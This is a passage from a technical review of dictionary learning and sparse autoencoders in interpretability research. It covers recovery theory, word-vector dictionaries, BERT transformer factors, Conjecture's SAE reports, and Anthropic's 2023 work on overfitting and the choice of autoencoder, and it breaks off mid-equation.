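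The guarantees for autoencoders are weaker. Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, studied a network with one ReLU layer, the same weights for encoding and decoding, and no sparsity penalty. Their data were noiseless sums of a few incoherent atoms with positive coefficients. They proved that if the weights are close to the true atoms and the thresholds are suitable, the ReLU layer will probably activate the right atoms and no others. They also proved that when the number of atoms is large, the average gradient of the reconstruction error almost vanishes in a small region around the true dictionary, so it barely pushes training that starts there away. They did not prove that training from a random start reaches this region, or even that the true dictionary is a minimum, although their simulations suggested that it is.

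Those simulations were easy cases, with only one or two active atoms out of 256 to 4,096. Coefficients ranged from 1 to 10, and for two active atoms the theorem guarantees only about a 78% chance that the layer treats any given atom correctly. Rangamani and colleagues also set the thresholds at 15% of the theorem's value so that the layer would recover a large share of the active atoms. Mukherjee (2020) reports in *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* that the gradient near the true dictionary became smaller as the number of atoms grew, as predicted.

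### Conditions that activations may not meet

All the recovery theorems assume that a true dictionary exists, but a network's activations may not be sums of a few fixed directions. If a feature is a circle, like the one Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on, no finite set of atoms along it is the correct one.

The assumption about how often atoms occur is probably the least realistic. If 4,096 atoms were equally common and ten were active at a time, each would be active on about 0.24% of tokens, and a given pair on about six tokens in a million. Features of language differ enormously in frequency, and many occur together. Features for Arabic script and Middle Eastern place names, for example, would co-occur far more often than this pair rate. If one feature never appeared without the other, it might be impossible to separate them from the data, as with atoms 1 and 2 above.

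Incoherence is doubtful for related features, since a network may benefit from giving similar meanings similar directions. The limit on active atoms is also strict. For n = 512, √n/log n is about 3.6, whereas SAEs on language models often use tens of active atoms, though the theorem leaves the constants open. A feature can be weakly present, with a coefficient close to zero. SAE coefficients are never negative, so they cannot average zero when active. An activation is a fixed function of the text, so the "noise" is whatever the dictionary leaves out. That may include rare features, and there is no reason to expect it to be independent across neurons.

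These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing to meet them doesn't prove that recovery fails. Later experiments on simulated activations, where the true features are known, and comparisons of repeated training runs give more direct evidence.

### Too many atoms and noisy data

Nobody knows how many features a network has, so interpretability researchers often choose a dictionary size they hope is large enough. The closest theoretical result to this situation is the one by Chidambaram and colleagues, described in the first section, that a large enough wrong dictionary can have lower reconstruction error than the true one even with unlimited data.

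If each coordinate carries independent noise of variance σ², fitting an activation with k fixed directions by least squares absorbs about kσ² of the noise energy. The wrong dictionary absorbs about 2kσ², because k blended atoms have roughly the freedom of 2k true ones. A stronger signal does not remove this advantage, although the wrong dictionary may then need more atoms.

The dictionary in the theorem needs a great many atoms, because it must contain a close match for every mixture of two true atoms, in any proportion. For 4,096 true atoms in 512 dimensions and codes of bounded size, the order of magnitude given in the first section, m²n, is about 8.6 billion. That is some 65,000 times the size of the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, so the theorem does not by itself predict noise fitting at practical sizes.

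Chidambaram and colleagues remark that the proof also works for cruder methods of finding the codes, provided they fit coefficients by least squares and do at least as well as a random choice of k atoms. A weaker search is therefore not enough to prevent overfitting. The theorem does not settle the case of SAEs, which compute their coefficients differently.

Their remedy, masking, turns the stricter held-out test from the first section into a training objective. The algorithm computes each code from the visible coordinates and adjusts the dictionary to reduce the error on the hidden ones. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that as the signal grows stronger relative to the noise, the true dictionary's masked error approaches the lowest possible value. Their proof requires that the visible parts of the atoms have little overlap and that the algorithm is given k. It does not rule out other dictionaries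 with equally low masked error.

They compared the standard and masked objectives on simulated data, using orthogonal matching pursuit to find the codes in both cases. The main test used 200 true atoms in 100 dimensions, five active atoms per sample, about as much noise energy as signal, and 1,000 training samples. The masked version computed codes from 90 coordinates and measured the error on the other ten, with a new random choice at each step. To score recovery, they averaged the distance from each true atom to its closest learned atom.

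Training with the standard objective moved every learned dictionary of more than 200 atoms further from the true one, whether the initial atoms were data samples or included all the true atoms. The masked objective recovered the true atoms better, and its advantage grew as the learned dictionary grew to 1,000 atoms. When the initial atoms included the true ones, the masked objective's error was nearly the same at every size. When they were data samples, masking improved the dictionary at every size except 1,000, where the dictionary had as many atoms as there were training samples and could memorise them. Masking also did better than the standard objective on larger problems, up to 500 true atoms in 250 dimensions, although error rose for both.

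The difference depended on noise. When Chidambaram and colleagues reduced the noise to about 1% of the signal energy, both objectives recovered the true atoms almost perfectly, even with 1,000 learned atoms. On noisier data, an oversized dictionary did harm at 400 atoms, far below the sizes in the theorem (m²n is four million for this problem). But training went over the same 1,000 samples 500 times, so some of the harm may have been sample overfitting to the noise in those samples. Using new samples at every step would have separated this from the effect of dictionary size.

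The recovery score also doesn't penalize surplus atoms. A dictionary with all 200 true atoms and 800 meaningless ones would score perfectly, but a researcher interpreting it would not know which atoms were true. Chidambaram and colleagues did not test masking on SAEs or on the activations of a language model. If the unexplained part of an activation is correlated across neurons, the visible coordinates help predict the hidden ones, and a dictionary could again lower its error by fitting noise.

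## Dictionaries for word vectors and transformers, 2015–2021

Dictionary learning reached language research through word vectors, also called word embeddings. A word vector is a list of numbers, typically 300, that represents one word. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn each word's vector from the words that occur near it in a large body of text, so "doctor" and "nurse" have similar vectors. People usually can't interpret the individual numbers, as with the neurons of a language model.

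A word has the same vector in every sentence, so a dictionary has at most one training example per word in the vocabulary. A dictionary of 1,000 atoms trained on 100,000 words has 100 examples per atom, compared with about 2,000 image patches per atom in Olshausen and Field's work. Sample overfitting was therefore a greater risk than it had been with images.

### Sparse codes for words

In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues wanted word vectors closer to the descriptions linguists use, which sort words into classes. They learned an overcomplete dictionary with an L1 penalty on the codes and used each word's code as its new vector. One variant allowed no negative coefficients. *Word Equations* (2020) reran their code with 3,000 atoms for comparison.

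Faruqui and colleagues used a word intrusion test to check whether the new dimensions were meaningful. A person sees several words that score highly on one dimension and one that doesn't, and tries to spot the odd one out. By this measure, the sparse vectors were more interpretable than the original ones.

However, an atom can pass this test without being a true direction. If the vector for "hospital" were used as an atom, its top words would include "nurse" and "doctor" without any dictionary learning. A better control would compare learned atoms with the vectors of randomly chosen words, much as Coates and Ng compared learned dictionaries with random image patches. Word intrusion also can't detect sample overfitting, because it uses no held-out words.

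Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the vector for a word with several meanings is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words. The vector for "tie", for example, would mix directions for clothing and for sports results. They used K-SVD to learn about 2,000 atoms and represented each word with at most five of them. They called the atoms "discourse atoms" because each one pointed towards words that occur in discussions of the same topic.

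Their test of meaning used senses taken from dictionaries. For each ambiguous word, the algorithm had to pick the correct senses from a list that also contained senses of other words. It did about as well as non-native English speakers who took the same test, and worse than native speakers. This is stronger evidence than a list of top words, because the right answers did not come from the atoms themselves.

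Arora, Li and colleagues also repeated the training from different random starting points, and a large share of the atoms in one dictionary had a close match in another. Atoms that only fit noise would probably change from run to run, so the matches are some evidence against noise fitting. But they don't rule out overfitting to the sample, because runs on the same words can produce atoms that fit the same chance patterns.

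*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) used a sparse autoencoder instead of sparse coding, six years before Bricken and colleagues did the same for a language model. Its objective added two penalties to the reconstruction error, one on units whose average activity exceeded a target and one on values that weren't close to 0 or 1. The second penalty stops a unit from meeting its target by being slightly active on every word. But Makhzani and Frey's objection to average targets still applies, because all the units could be fully active on the same few words without triggering either penalty.

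Subramanian and colleagues added random noise to the word vectors they fed the network, which discourages codes that depend on tiny details of the input. But the network is still trained to reproduce the original vectors, so atoms can fit noise that was already in them.

SPINE's vectors were more interpretable than Faruqui and colleagues' vectors, but this doesn't show that the autoencoder overfitted less, because the two methods differ in their penalties and training noise as well as their encoders. A trained autoencoder can encode words outside its training set, so it would have been easy to compare its errors on training words and new words, but the interpretability tests didn't include that comparison.

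### A thousand word factors

In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) learned 1,000 atoms, which they called word factors, to see what existing 300-dimensional word vectors contained. They required nonnegative coefficients and computed them for each vector with the iterative method FISTA.

They named each factor after its top words, for example "medical", "superlative" or "female". The vector for "apple" combined "technology", "fruit", "dessert" and "organism" factors. They could not interpret somewhat less than 10% of the factors. Some of these were weakly active on more than a tenth of the vocabulary, and others grouped rare or common words regardless of meaning.

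Zhang and colleagues suspected that their sampling had caused part of this. They drew 100 words at each of 200,000 training steps, in proportion to the words' frequency in text. A word that makes up 1% of text would have come up about 200,000 times, and one that occurs once in a hundred million words would probably never have come up. Such rare words could have served as an improvised held-out set, though an imperfect one because they differ from common words in other ways.

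One of their checks compared the factors with word counts. The vector for "king" had a large "bedding" factor, presumably because of king-size beds, when GloVe was trained on web pages, but not when it was trained on Wikipedia. In Wikipedia, "king" occurred more than 30 times as often with the top words of the "royal" factor as with those of the "bedding" factor, so the absence of "bedding" matched a real difference between the texts.

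They also checked whether the factors were copies of word vectors. For twelve named factors, the similarity to the nearest word ranged from 0.56 to 0.80, where 1 would be an exact copy. The "fruit" factor, for example, was closest to "peaches". These factors are not copies, but most are close enough to a single word that a comparison with random word vectors would still have been useful.

The factors also improved performance on analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to what?" The usual method finds the answer by vector arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues also required the answer to be more active on a relevant group of factors, such as "female", than the words on the other side of the relation. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 78.0% with GloVe vectors, and it also rose with three other embedding methods. However, this requirement uses information about the type of answer that vector arithmetic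 doesn't use, so the gain can't be credited to the factors alone.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that the factors were qualitatively similar across embedding methods and training settings. They did not measure how closely the atoms from repeated runs matched, and they published no reconstruction error for held-out words.

### One dictionary for all of BERT's layers

Zhang and colleagues suggested transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, as the next step, because a transformer gives a word a different vector in each context. Yun, Chen and colleagues did this in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). Their team included Olshausen and LeCun, who had worked on the early sparse coding and predictive sparse decomposition papers, respectively. The team described the activations as a "linear superposition" of factors, by which they meant only a weighted sum.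 The superposition hypothesis did not become a research programme until the following year.

Yun and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The version they used has 12 layers, each with an activation of 768 numbers per token. Every layer adds its result to what it receives from the layer below, so information from an early layer can persist to the last one. They therefore pooled the activations from all 12 layers and learned a single dictionary, which let them follow the same atom from layer to layer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues described their own approach as similar.

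The codes again came from FISTA, with no negative coefficients. Yun and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations, although 300 were usually enough. After each batch of 200 activations, the algorithm updated the atoms in one step, giving less weight to common words. The 200,000 steps took about two days on one graphics card.

The number of atoms is unclear. The paper says only that the dictionary "typically" has more atoms than the activation has dimensions, which would mean more than 768, and the highest-numbered factor it illustrates is 386. Bricken and colleagues described the result as "an undercomplete basis", meaning one with fewer atoms than dimensions. The paper doesn't support that description, but it doesn't rule it out either, because "typically" may refer to the method in general. The dictionary could also have had more than 768 atoms but fewer than 9,216, the number of dimensions in all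 12 layers together, but Bricken and colleagues don't say they counted this way.

### Three kinds of transformer factor

Yun and colleagues called the atoms transformer factors. They averaged a factor's 1,000 largest coefficients in each layer to find where in BERT it was strongest. Factors that peaked in early layers usually responded to one meaning of a word. Most that peaked after layer 6 responded to patterns within a sentence, such as a measurement followed by its conversion in brackets, or across a longer passage, such as the opening of a biography.

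Yun and colleagues' most careful check was of factor 30, which responds to "left" as a verb, as in "she left the house". They used the Brown corpus, a collection of texts with a part-of-speech label on every word. At the input to BERT, the factor was no more active on the verb than on other uses of "left". By layer 4, a classifier using only the factor's coefficient distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 96.5%. A BERT model trained for part-of-speech tagging scored 96.3%, and a conventional tagger scored 94.1%. The comparison favours the factor, since its classifier only had to handle one word. But the labels were independent of the dictionary, and a classifier with a single input is unlikely to overfit.

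For ten sentence-level factors, they counted how many of the 200 strongest examples matched the factor's description. In layer 10, more than 95% matched for eight of the factors. The factor for conversions in brackets had no matches in layers 4 and 6, then 64.5% in layer 8 and 95.5% in layer 10. These percentages don't cover weaker activations, where a factor might respond to something else. The examples also overlap, so fewer than 200 are independent. Of the 15 that the paper lists for the "African names" factor, six mention the same man, Mwanga, apparently in the same article, and some are nearly identical extracts.

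Some descriptions are questionable as well. The examples for a factor labelled "male name" include passages about a dinosaur and a mushroom. Many of the other examples contain initials or "jr.", so the factor may respond to abbreviations.

Yun and colleagues also tested a description by editing sentences. Factor 35 was supposed to detect several adjectives in a row, and its top example came from a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". The table shows the factor's coefficient in layer 8 for this sentence and others.

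| Sentence | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 |
| Different positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| New sentence praising a book with three adjectives | 7.9 |
| First three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives | 6.2 |
| Most adjectives replaced by an "unknown" token | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

Yun and colleagues took these results as confirmation that the factor detects consecutive adjectives, and it clearly responds to more than the exact wording of its top example. However, the activation of such a detector should fall more when the adjectives are removed than when neutral ones replace them, and the opposite happened. The factor may respond partly to reviewers' emphatic opinions.

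For patterns that span a longer passage, they replaced random tokens with an "unknown" token and fitted a linear model to estimate how much each token contributed to the coefficient. For the biography factor, names, birth dates, family relations and careers contributed most. One factor responded to repetitive passages, whatever text was repeated.

### What these checks could detect

The paper reports no reconstruction error for training or held-out activations, and it doesn't compare repeated runs or dictionaries trained on random data. The only baseline was BERT's individual dimensions, which showed no clear meaning. Yun and colleagues put the factors on a website so readers could look beyond the selected examples. This helps against cherry-picking, but it can't distinguish true directions from arbitrary ones that happen to pass near similar activations.

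Sample overfitting was probably modest. The 200,000 batches contained 40 million activations, or 40,000 per atom if the dictionary had 1,000 atoms. The effective sample size was lower, because activations for the same token in neighbouring layers are similar and training may have used some activations more than once.

Noise fitting and the recovery of features that BERT itself does not use are harder to rule out. The result for "left" shows that BERT's activations contain the distinction, but not that BERT uses it, because Yun and colleagues did not test how changing the factor affects the output. Their results neither confirm nor contradict Bricken and colleagues' later concern about iterative methods.

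## Superposition and the first sparse autoencoders on language models, 2022 to May 2023

Yun and colleagues treated BERT's activations as sums of a few factors, but they had no theory of why a network would store information that way. Superposition, which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated in small artificial networks in September 2022, provided one. Elhage and colleagues also gave dictionary learning a more ambitious goal, which was to list every feature of a network. A complete list might let a safety researcher show that no feature related to deception takes part in a particular computation, which even a large collection of interpretable examples can't do if it is incomplete.

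### Three strategies

Elhage and colleagues proposed three ways of dealing with superposition, one of which was to train models without it. An L1 penalty on the hidden activations eliminated superposition in their toy networks, but it did so by removing the less important features, so the networks performed worse. They expected a large loss of performance in language models, where many features are very rare and can share dimensions with little interference. Researchers have since kept trying to build models without superposition.

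Another strategy, "approach 2", uses dictionary learning to find the overlapping directions in a trained model's activations. This doesn't change the model, so it can't harm the model's performance.

The last strategy combines the two. Training should lead to the amount of superposition that minimises the model's loss, and the loss hardly changes near a minimum. Slightly reducing superposition should therefore barely increase the loss, and it might make the remaining features easier to decode.

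Decoding a model requires choosing the number of atoms, and there is little theory to guide the choice. Elhage and colleagues adapted a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If each feature is active with probability p, a layer of n dimensions can hold at most on the order of n/(p ln(1/p)) features. Ignoring an unknown constant factor, that is about 145 features per dimension if each feature is active on one token in 1,000, and about 8,700 if each is active on one in 100,000.

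### A test with known features

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture tried approach 2 with a sparse autoencoder, which they chose because it was one of the simplest and most scalable methods. Their interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, does not present the autoencoder as a remedy for overfitting.

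They began with artificial activations, for which they knew the right answer. They picked 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and built each activation from about five of them, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. They used some directions more often than others. The existing guarantees did not cover a problem this hard. The largest overlap among that many random directions is typically about 0.28. At that overlap, Makhzani and Frey's condition guarantees that a single pass picks the right atoms only when one atom is active.

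To measure recovery, they introduced the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each true direction, it takes the most similar learned atom and then averages the similarities:

MMCS = (1/G) Σᵢ maxⱼ (fᵢ · dⱼ).

Here f₁ to f_G are the true directions, the dⱼ are the atoms, and all have unit length. A score of 1 means the dictionary contains an exact copy of every true direction. A dictionary of 512 random atoms would score about 0.19, because with so many atoms one of them usually lies somewhat near any given direction. Surplus atoms do not lower MMCS, just as they did not lower the score Chidambaram and colleagues used. Duplicate atoms do not lower MMCS either.

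The SAE recovered the true directions when the coefficient α on its L1 penalty was between about 0.03 and 0.3. This slightly surprised the Conjecture team, who had thought an SAE might reconstruct the data well using the wrong atoms. That did happen when the penalty was too weak, so they could not use reconstruction error to choose α.

They then varied the size of the dictionary with α fixed at 0.1. Dictionaries up to eight times too large still recovered the true directions almost completely, although the score fell slowly as the dictionary grew. When they varied both settings, larger dictionaries needed larger values of α. Much of this pattern probably comes from the way they wrote the loss:

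‖x − Ds‖²/n + α‖s‖₁/m.

Multiplying by n gives the objective from the first section, with λ = αn/m. At α = 0.1, λ is 0.05 for 512 atoms but only about 0.006 for 4,096. The penalty was therefore eight times weaker for the larger dictionary, which may explain the slow fall in recovery better than the extra atoms do. One reader suspected this kind of scaling, and the team confirmed it but defended it as practical. Sharkey later called it "pretty silly", because the penalty should not weaken as the dictionary grows if the number of true features stays the same.

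The SAEs' tolerance of oversized dictionaries seems to conflict with Chidambaram and colleagues' experiments, in which surplus atoms moved the learned dictionary further from the true one. Noise probably explains the difference, since the Conjecture team's artificial activations had none, and Chidambaram and colleagues' oversized dictionaries also did well when there was little noise. The Conjecture team also tried denoising autoencoders, which receive noisy inputs but learn to rebuild the clean originals. These recovered the true directions slightly less well than ordinary SAEs, but their training targets contained no noise, so the experiment did not test whether an SAE fits noise in its data.

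The data were easy in other ways too. Readers objected that two features per dimension is very mild superposition, and the team agreed that real networks probably have much more interference. The team had also tried to make some features occur together, but a reader pointed out that the procedure correlated only the features' probabilities. Once those probabilities were set, each feature occurred independently of the others. Other researchers, including Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, reproduced the results on artificial data.

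### A language model without an answer key

Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so MMCS cannot measure recovery there. The Conjecture team looked for indirect signs of a correct dictionary and found three that worked on the artificial data:

- Dead atoms, which are never active, appeared mainly when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong.
- As the penalty increased, the reconstruction error stayed flat for a while and then jumped. Recovery was good in the flat range.
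- Dictionaries of different sizes agreed most when the smaller one had the right number of atoms. The team measured this by computing MMCS with the smaller dictionary in place of the true directions.

The third sign rests on the idea that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, which holds if the data have a single true dictionary. However, as with the repeated runs on word vectors, dictionaries can also agree because they overfit to the same sample.

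The team then trained SAEs on a six-layer, 31-million-parameter language model that they had trained on Wikipedia text. The activations they report came from the 1,024 neurons in the second layer's MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. All three signs were inconclusive. No atoms died, even in the largest dictionary of 102,400. The losses had no clear peak at any size. Agreement between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4, whereas random dictionaries would score about 0.14 if their directions were spread evenly. The SAEs therefore probably had something in common, but an average of 0.4 could mean that all the atoms matched loosely or that some matched closely and the rest hardly at all. Readers asked for the full distribution of similarities, which would have distinguished these cases.

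Taken at face value, the absence of dead atoms suggested that the layer held more than 100,000 features. That would be 100 for each MLP neuron, or 400 for each dimension of the model's residual stream, the running total that each layer adds its result to. The team called this "very weak, tentative evidence".

Fitting noise could produce the same pattern. A surplus atom can often lower the training error slightly by fitting quirks in a few activations, so it stays active even though it matches no feature. This is plausible because the team stored only about 15 million activations, fewer than 150 for each atom in the largest dictionary.

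One reader asked whether the reported losses came from training or test data, and warned that overfitting to noise could use many atoms unless the activations far outnumbered the parameters. The team replied that they were training losses and that it strongly suspected it had used too few activations. Without a loss on held-out activations, the size of any overfitting is unknown. The team was using a sparse autoencoder, the same method that Anthropic later adopted after reporting overfitting with standard dictionary learning.

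As a control, the same reader proposed training SAEs on data that clearly lack many features, such as a dozen Gaussian clusters or random points in a square. If the signs still pointed to a large dictionary, they would be false positives. The team was curious about the result, but neither the interim report nor its 2023 update includes this test.

The team also suggested possible explanations other than overfitting. The dictionaries might still have been too small, the atoms might have needed more training even though the loss had levelled off, or a real feature might cover a range of directions instead of one. MLP activations are also mostly positive, unlike the artificial data.

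### The April 2023 update

The team next tried a much smaller language model, with a residual stream of 16 dimensions. *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (Sharkey, 2023) described SAEs trained on the 64 MLP neurons in the model's third layer. The team had also made the artificial data harder, with 512 true directions in 64 dimensions. The plots for the artificial data and the language model now looked much more alike. Sharkey very tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, of which about 600 were easy to label.

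The slides accompanying *Minor sparse coding update*, by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, list 31 randomly chosen atoms. Some have clear descriptions, such as full stops after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", or the 9 in dates of the form 19xx. Six are labelled polysemantic or possibly polysemantic, and another may be broken. A few of the remaining descriptions also join unrelated things, such as the word "rational" and the concept of a terrorist. Sharkey and colleagues left a comparison with individual neurons and random directions to future work, so the sample can't show how much the SAE improved on either.

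Sharkey suspected that the plots had differed before because the earlier SAEs were "severely undertrained". An undertrained SAE has not yet fitted its training activations well, whereas one trained on too little data can overfit, which means it fits the peculiarities of those activations. Both problems can make dictionaries disagree, and a longer run on fresh activations would help with both. The April comparison can't separate these two explanations because the team had also changed the model and the artificial data.

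In a later comment on the interim report, Sharkey again blamed undertraining for the language model results. He regretted publishing a specific number of features, 100,000, because many people took it too seriously despite the warnings around it. He also thought that SAEs probably split features too finely and find directions that are separable in the activations but that the network doesn't use. An SAE could therefore also recover structure beyond what the network uses, even though its encoder is weaker than an iterative search.

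### Memorised examples in superposition

A network can itself overfit, which makes it harder to judge a dictionary trained on its activations. The toy networks of 2022 were trained on unlimited data. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained similar networks on limited datasets. There were 10,000 possible features, each present in an example with probability 0.001, and the network had to compress each example to two numbers and then reconstruct it.

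With few training examples, the network memorised each one by giving it its own direction. The examples lay at the corners of a regular polygon, while the directions of the features were scattered irregularly. With many examples, the network represented five features in a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. As the number of examples increased between these extremes, the error on new examples rose before it fell again. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the experiment with features of different frequencies and found that networks with two hidden dimensions switched to general features once each feature had occurred about ten times in the training data.

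The July 2023 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's series of informal research notes, revised this account. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan found that poor optimisation had caused the confusing middle range. The memorising solution had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, by which point each feature had occurred about 500 times. Above about 1,000 examples, this solution stored clusters of similar examples instead of single ones. Networks that learned general features from fewer than about 500,000 examples did so because poor optimisation kept them from finding the memorising solution, which fitted the training data better. Anthropic expected such failures to be much rarer in networks with more dimensions.

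Henighan and colleagues left open whether real models memorise in this way. If they do, an atom that is active on only one passage could match a direction the model uses to reproduce that passage, or it could be an artefact of the dictionary's training. New text would activate neither kind of atom, so a held-out test couldn't distinguish them. A researcher would have to suppress the direction and check whether the model could still reproduce the passage.

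### Anthropic's notes of May 2023

In a comment on the Conjecture report, an Anthropic researcher wrote that the company had also been training autoencoders on activations. On artificial data, Anthropic had found clear bends in the loss that marked the right dictionary size, but on real data it had found none. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online papers, describes trials of several dictionary learning algorithms on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Many of the features looked interpretable, often corresponding to one way of drawing a digit, and had matching effects on the output.

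Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2023 announced that the team was concentrating on approach 2 and preparing a large, systematic investigation. Bricken and his co-authors reported finding codes that seemed to suggest simple explanations, but nothing had yet persuaded them that these were the "fundamental truth" of the models rather than a convenient view that revealed some features and hid others.

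They also proposed a new way to choose the number of atoms. A dictionary that is too small misses features, while one that is too large may split a true feature into several. They suggested defining features as the simplest factorisation of the activations, and they measured simplicity by the "total information" needed to write down both the dictionary and the codes. They estimated this by sorting the entries of each matrix into a histogram of 100 bins. Each entry in a bin that holds a share p of the entries takes −log₂ p bits to write down, so common values such as zero take fewer bits than rare ones.

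The total number of bits can be lowest when the dictionary has its true size. Suppose 64 features share 32 dimensions, three are active at a time, and each non-zero coefficient takes 5 bits. With the true dictionary, recording which atoms are active takes about 17.5 bits per activation and the coefficients take another 15, for a total of 32.5. With 128 atoms, of which three are still active, the total rises to 35.5 bits because there are more atoms to choose from. With only 32 atoms in general position, the code can still reconstruct every activation exactly, but it usually needs all 32 coefficients, which take 160 bits. A larger dictionary also takes more bits to store.

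The team tested the measure on synthetic data, made by randomly projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions. The learning method was essentially MOD with a coding step that solved the L1 problem (LASSO). The team varied the penalty and the number of atoms, and plotted reconstruction error against total information. The solutions "bounced" when the dictionary reached the true size. For any dictionary of another size, one of the true size did at least as well on both measures. The best MMCS scores also occurred at the true size.

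Anthropic wrote that similar bounces in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find. The synthetic data had a definite number of features and, as described, no noise, so the experiment is a favourable case. The measure also depends on the amount of data. More activations increase the total length of the codes but not the size of the dictionary, so with enough data a larger dictionary can score better even if it shortens each code only slightly.

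In a separate note, "Dictionary Learning Worries", Tom Henighan and Chris Olah asked whether dictionary learning solves the right problem. If activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, dictionary learning offers well-established tools for finding those directions. But they thought interpretability researchers might want to solve a subtly different problem. They wrote that their concerns favoured the kind of sparse autoencoder the Conjecture team had used over "a full-blown dictionary learning setup".

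They described the advantage of SAEs as finding only true features. This claim is about which atoms a method finds, so it is closer to noise fitting or recovery beyond the model than to a gap between training and held-out error. The bounce experiment doesn't test the claim, because it used only the iterative method, which found the right number of features on synthetic data.

Henighan and Olah also saw a serious disadvantage in SAEs, which in their experience were more fragile than standard dictionary learning and more sensitive to their settings. They hoped for a method that found only true features and trained as reliably as standard dictionary learning. They added that correlated features might be hard to separate with either approach.

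## Anthropic's report of overfitting and its choice of a weaker method, October 2023

Five months after those notes, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a small language model and reported that most of the atoms were interpretable. They mention overfitting by standard dictionary learning only once, in half a sentence of the introduction.

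### What Anthropic published about overfitting

In that sentence, Bricken and colleagues write that they "developed counterexamples" which persuaded them that using sparse training to avoid superposition doesn't prevent polysemantic neurons, and that standard dictionary learning overfits. They work through a counterexample to sparse training later in the paper, but give none for overfitting.

According to the paper's credits, seven of the authors tried traditional dictionary learning and SAEs on toy problems and on small networks that recognise MNIST digits. Much of this work was a search for ways to measure whether dictionary learning had succeeded in a simple case. Bricken and colleagues write that the experiments also "clarified challenges with traditional dictionary learning", but they don't name the challenges.

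Anthropic did publish some of its early experiments in the Transformer Circuits Thread. In the May 2023 notes, an iterative method close to MOD found the true number of features in synthetic data. The MNIST note described features that looked interpretable. Neither result is an example of overfitting.

Bricken's doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), reprints the paper as its fourth chapter, with the same half-sentence and the same credits. Its table of contents lists no section on overfitting in dictionary learning, where unpublished experiments might have appeared, and the other chapters are about models of memory and training networks on noisy data.

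The evidence for the claim therefore appears never to have been published, and outsiders can't check which algorithm overfitted, on what data, or by how much. The claim may still be right, since several experienced researchers had tried these methods for months.

### Scale and strength

Bricken and colleagues give two reasons for their choice of method, without naming overfitting in either. They tried several classic methods before settling on the SAE. They cite MOD and K-SVD as examples of such methods but don't say which ones they tried.

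Anthropic chose an SAE partly because it thought that finding the features of a model trained on varied text would take a very large number of activations, which an SAE can process with little compute. In Yun and colleagues' work on BERT, an iterative method took about two days on one graphics card to process 40 million activations. At that speed, the 8.2 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used would have taken more than a year. This comparison is rough, because Yun and colleagues ran more iterations than they needed and Anthropic could have used many cards. An iterative method would have taken a lot of compute, but it probably wouldn't have been impossible.

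The other reason was the worry, described in the first section, that iterative methods are "too strong", since a network can't be solving an NP-hard problem. Bricken and colleagues add that an SAE has nearly the same architecture as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the layer at getting features out of superposition.

The NP-hardness of the exact problem has little bearing on these methods, because MOD and K-SVD don't solve that problem either. Their coding steps search greedily or solve an easier version. Gregor and LeCun showed with LISTA that a network with a few layers can approximate an iterative method, so iterative methods and deep networks differ in degree.

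A similar architecture also doesn't guarantee similar power. The largest SAE had 256 times as many hidden units as the MLP layer whose activations it received. The language model had only one layer, so its MLP activations passed through no further neurons, and everything after them was linear apart from a normalisation step and the final conversion to probabilities. The SAE applies another ReLU to those activations, so it can detect combinations of neurons that the model has no later neurons to detect.

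A weaker version of the argument is still reasonable. If nobody can test which features a model uses, a method that computes codes roughly the way a network would is a safer default than one that runs hundreds of iterations. Bricken and colleagues presented the argument only as a concern.

### Which kind of overfitting

"Overfitting" ordinarily means sample overfitting, and the early experiments could easily have produced it. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, or 60 per atom for a dictionary of 1,000 atoms. But an iterative method would also benefit from billions of fresh activations, so an SAE helps mainly by making it practical to train on that much data.

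Reading "overfitting" as recovery beyond the model fits the text better. Immediately after the sentence about overfitting, Bricken and colleagues introduce the SAE as a "weak" algorithm. It would be odd to present weakness as an advantage unless the problem with the other methods was their strength. This reading also matches the "too strong" argument and the notes of May 2023, in which Henighan and Olah hoped for a method that would find only true features.

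Another possibility is that Bricken and colleagues meant noise fitting. The word "counterexamples" could refer to toy data with known features, on which dictionary learning found atoms that matched none of those features. However, nothing else in the paper supports this reading, and they may have had more than one problem in mind.

### The autoencoder

Anthropic's language model had one attention block and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They chose such a small model partly because it probably has fewer features than a larger one, and partly because each feature's effect on the output is nearly linear and therefore easy to calculate.

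The SAE has the form described in the first section, with the code s = ReLU(W(x − b) + c) and the reconstruction x̂ = Ds + b. Training minimises the average over all activations of

‖x − x̂‖²/n + λ‖s‖₁,

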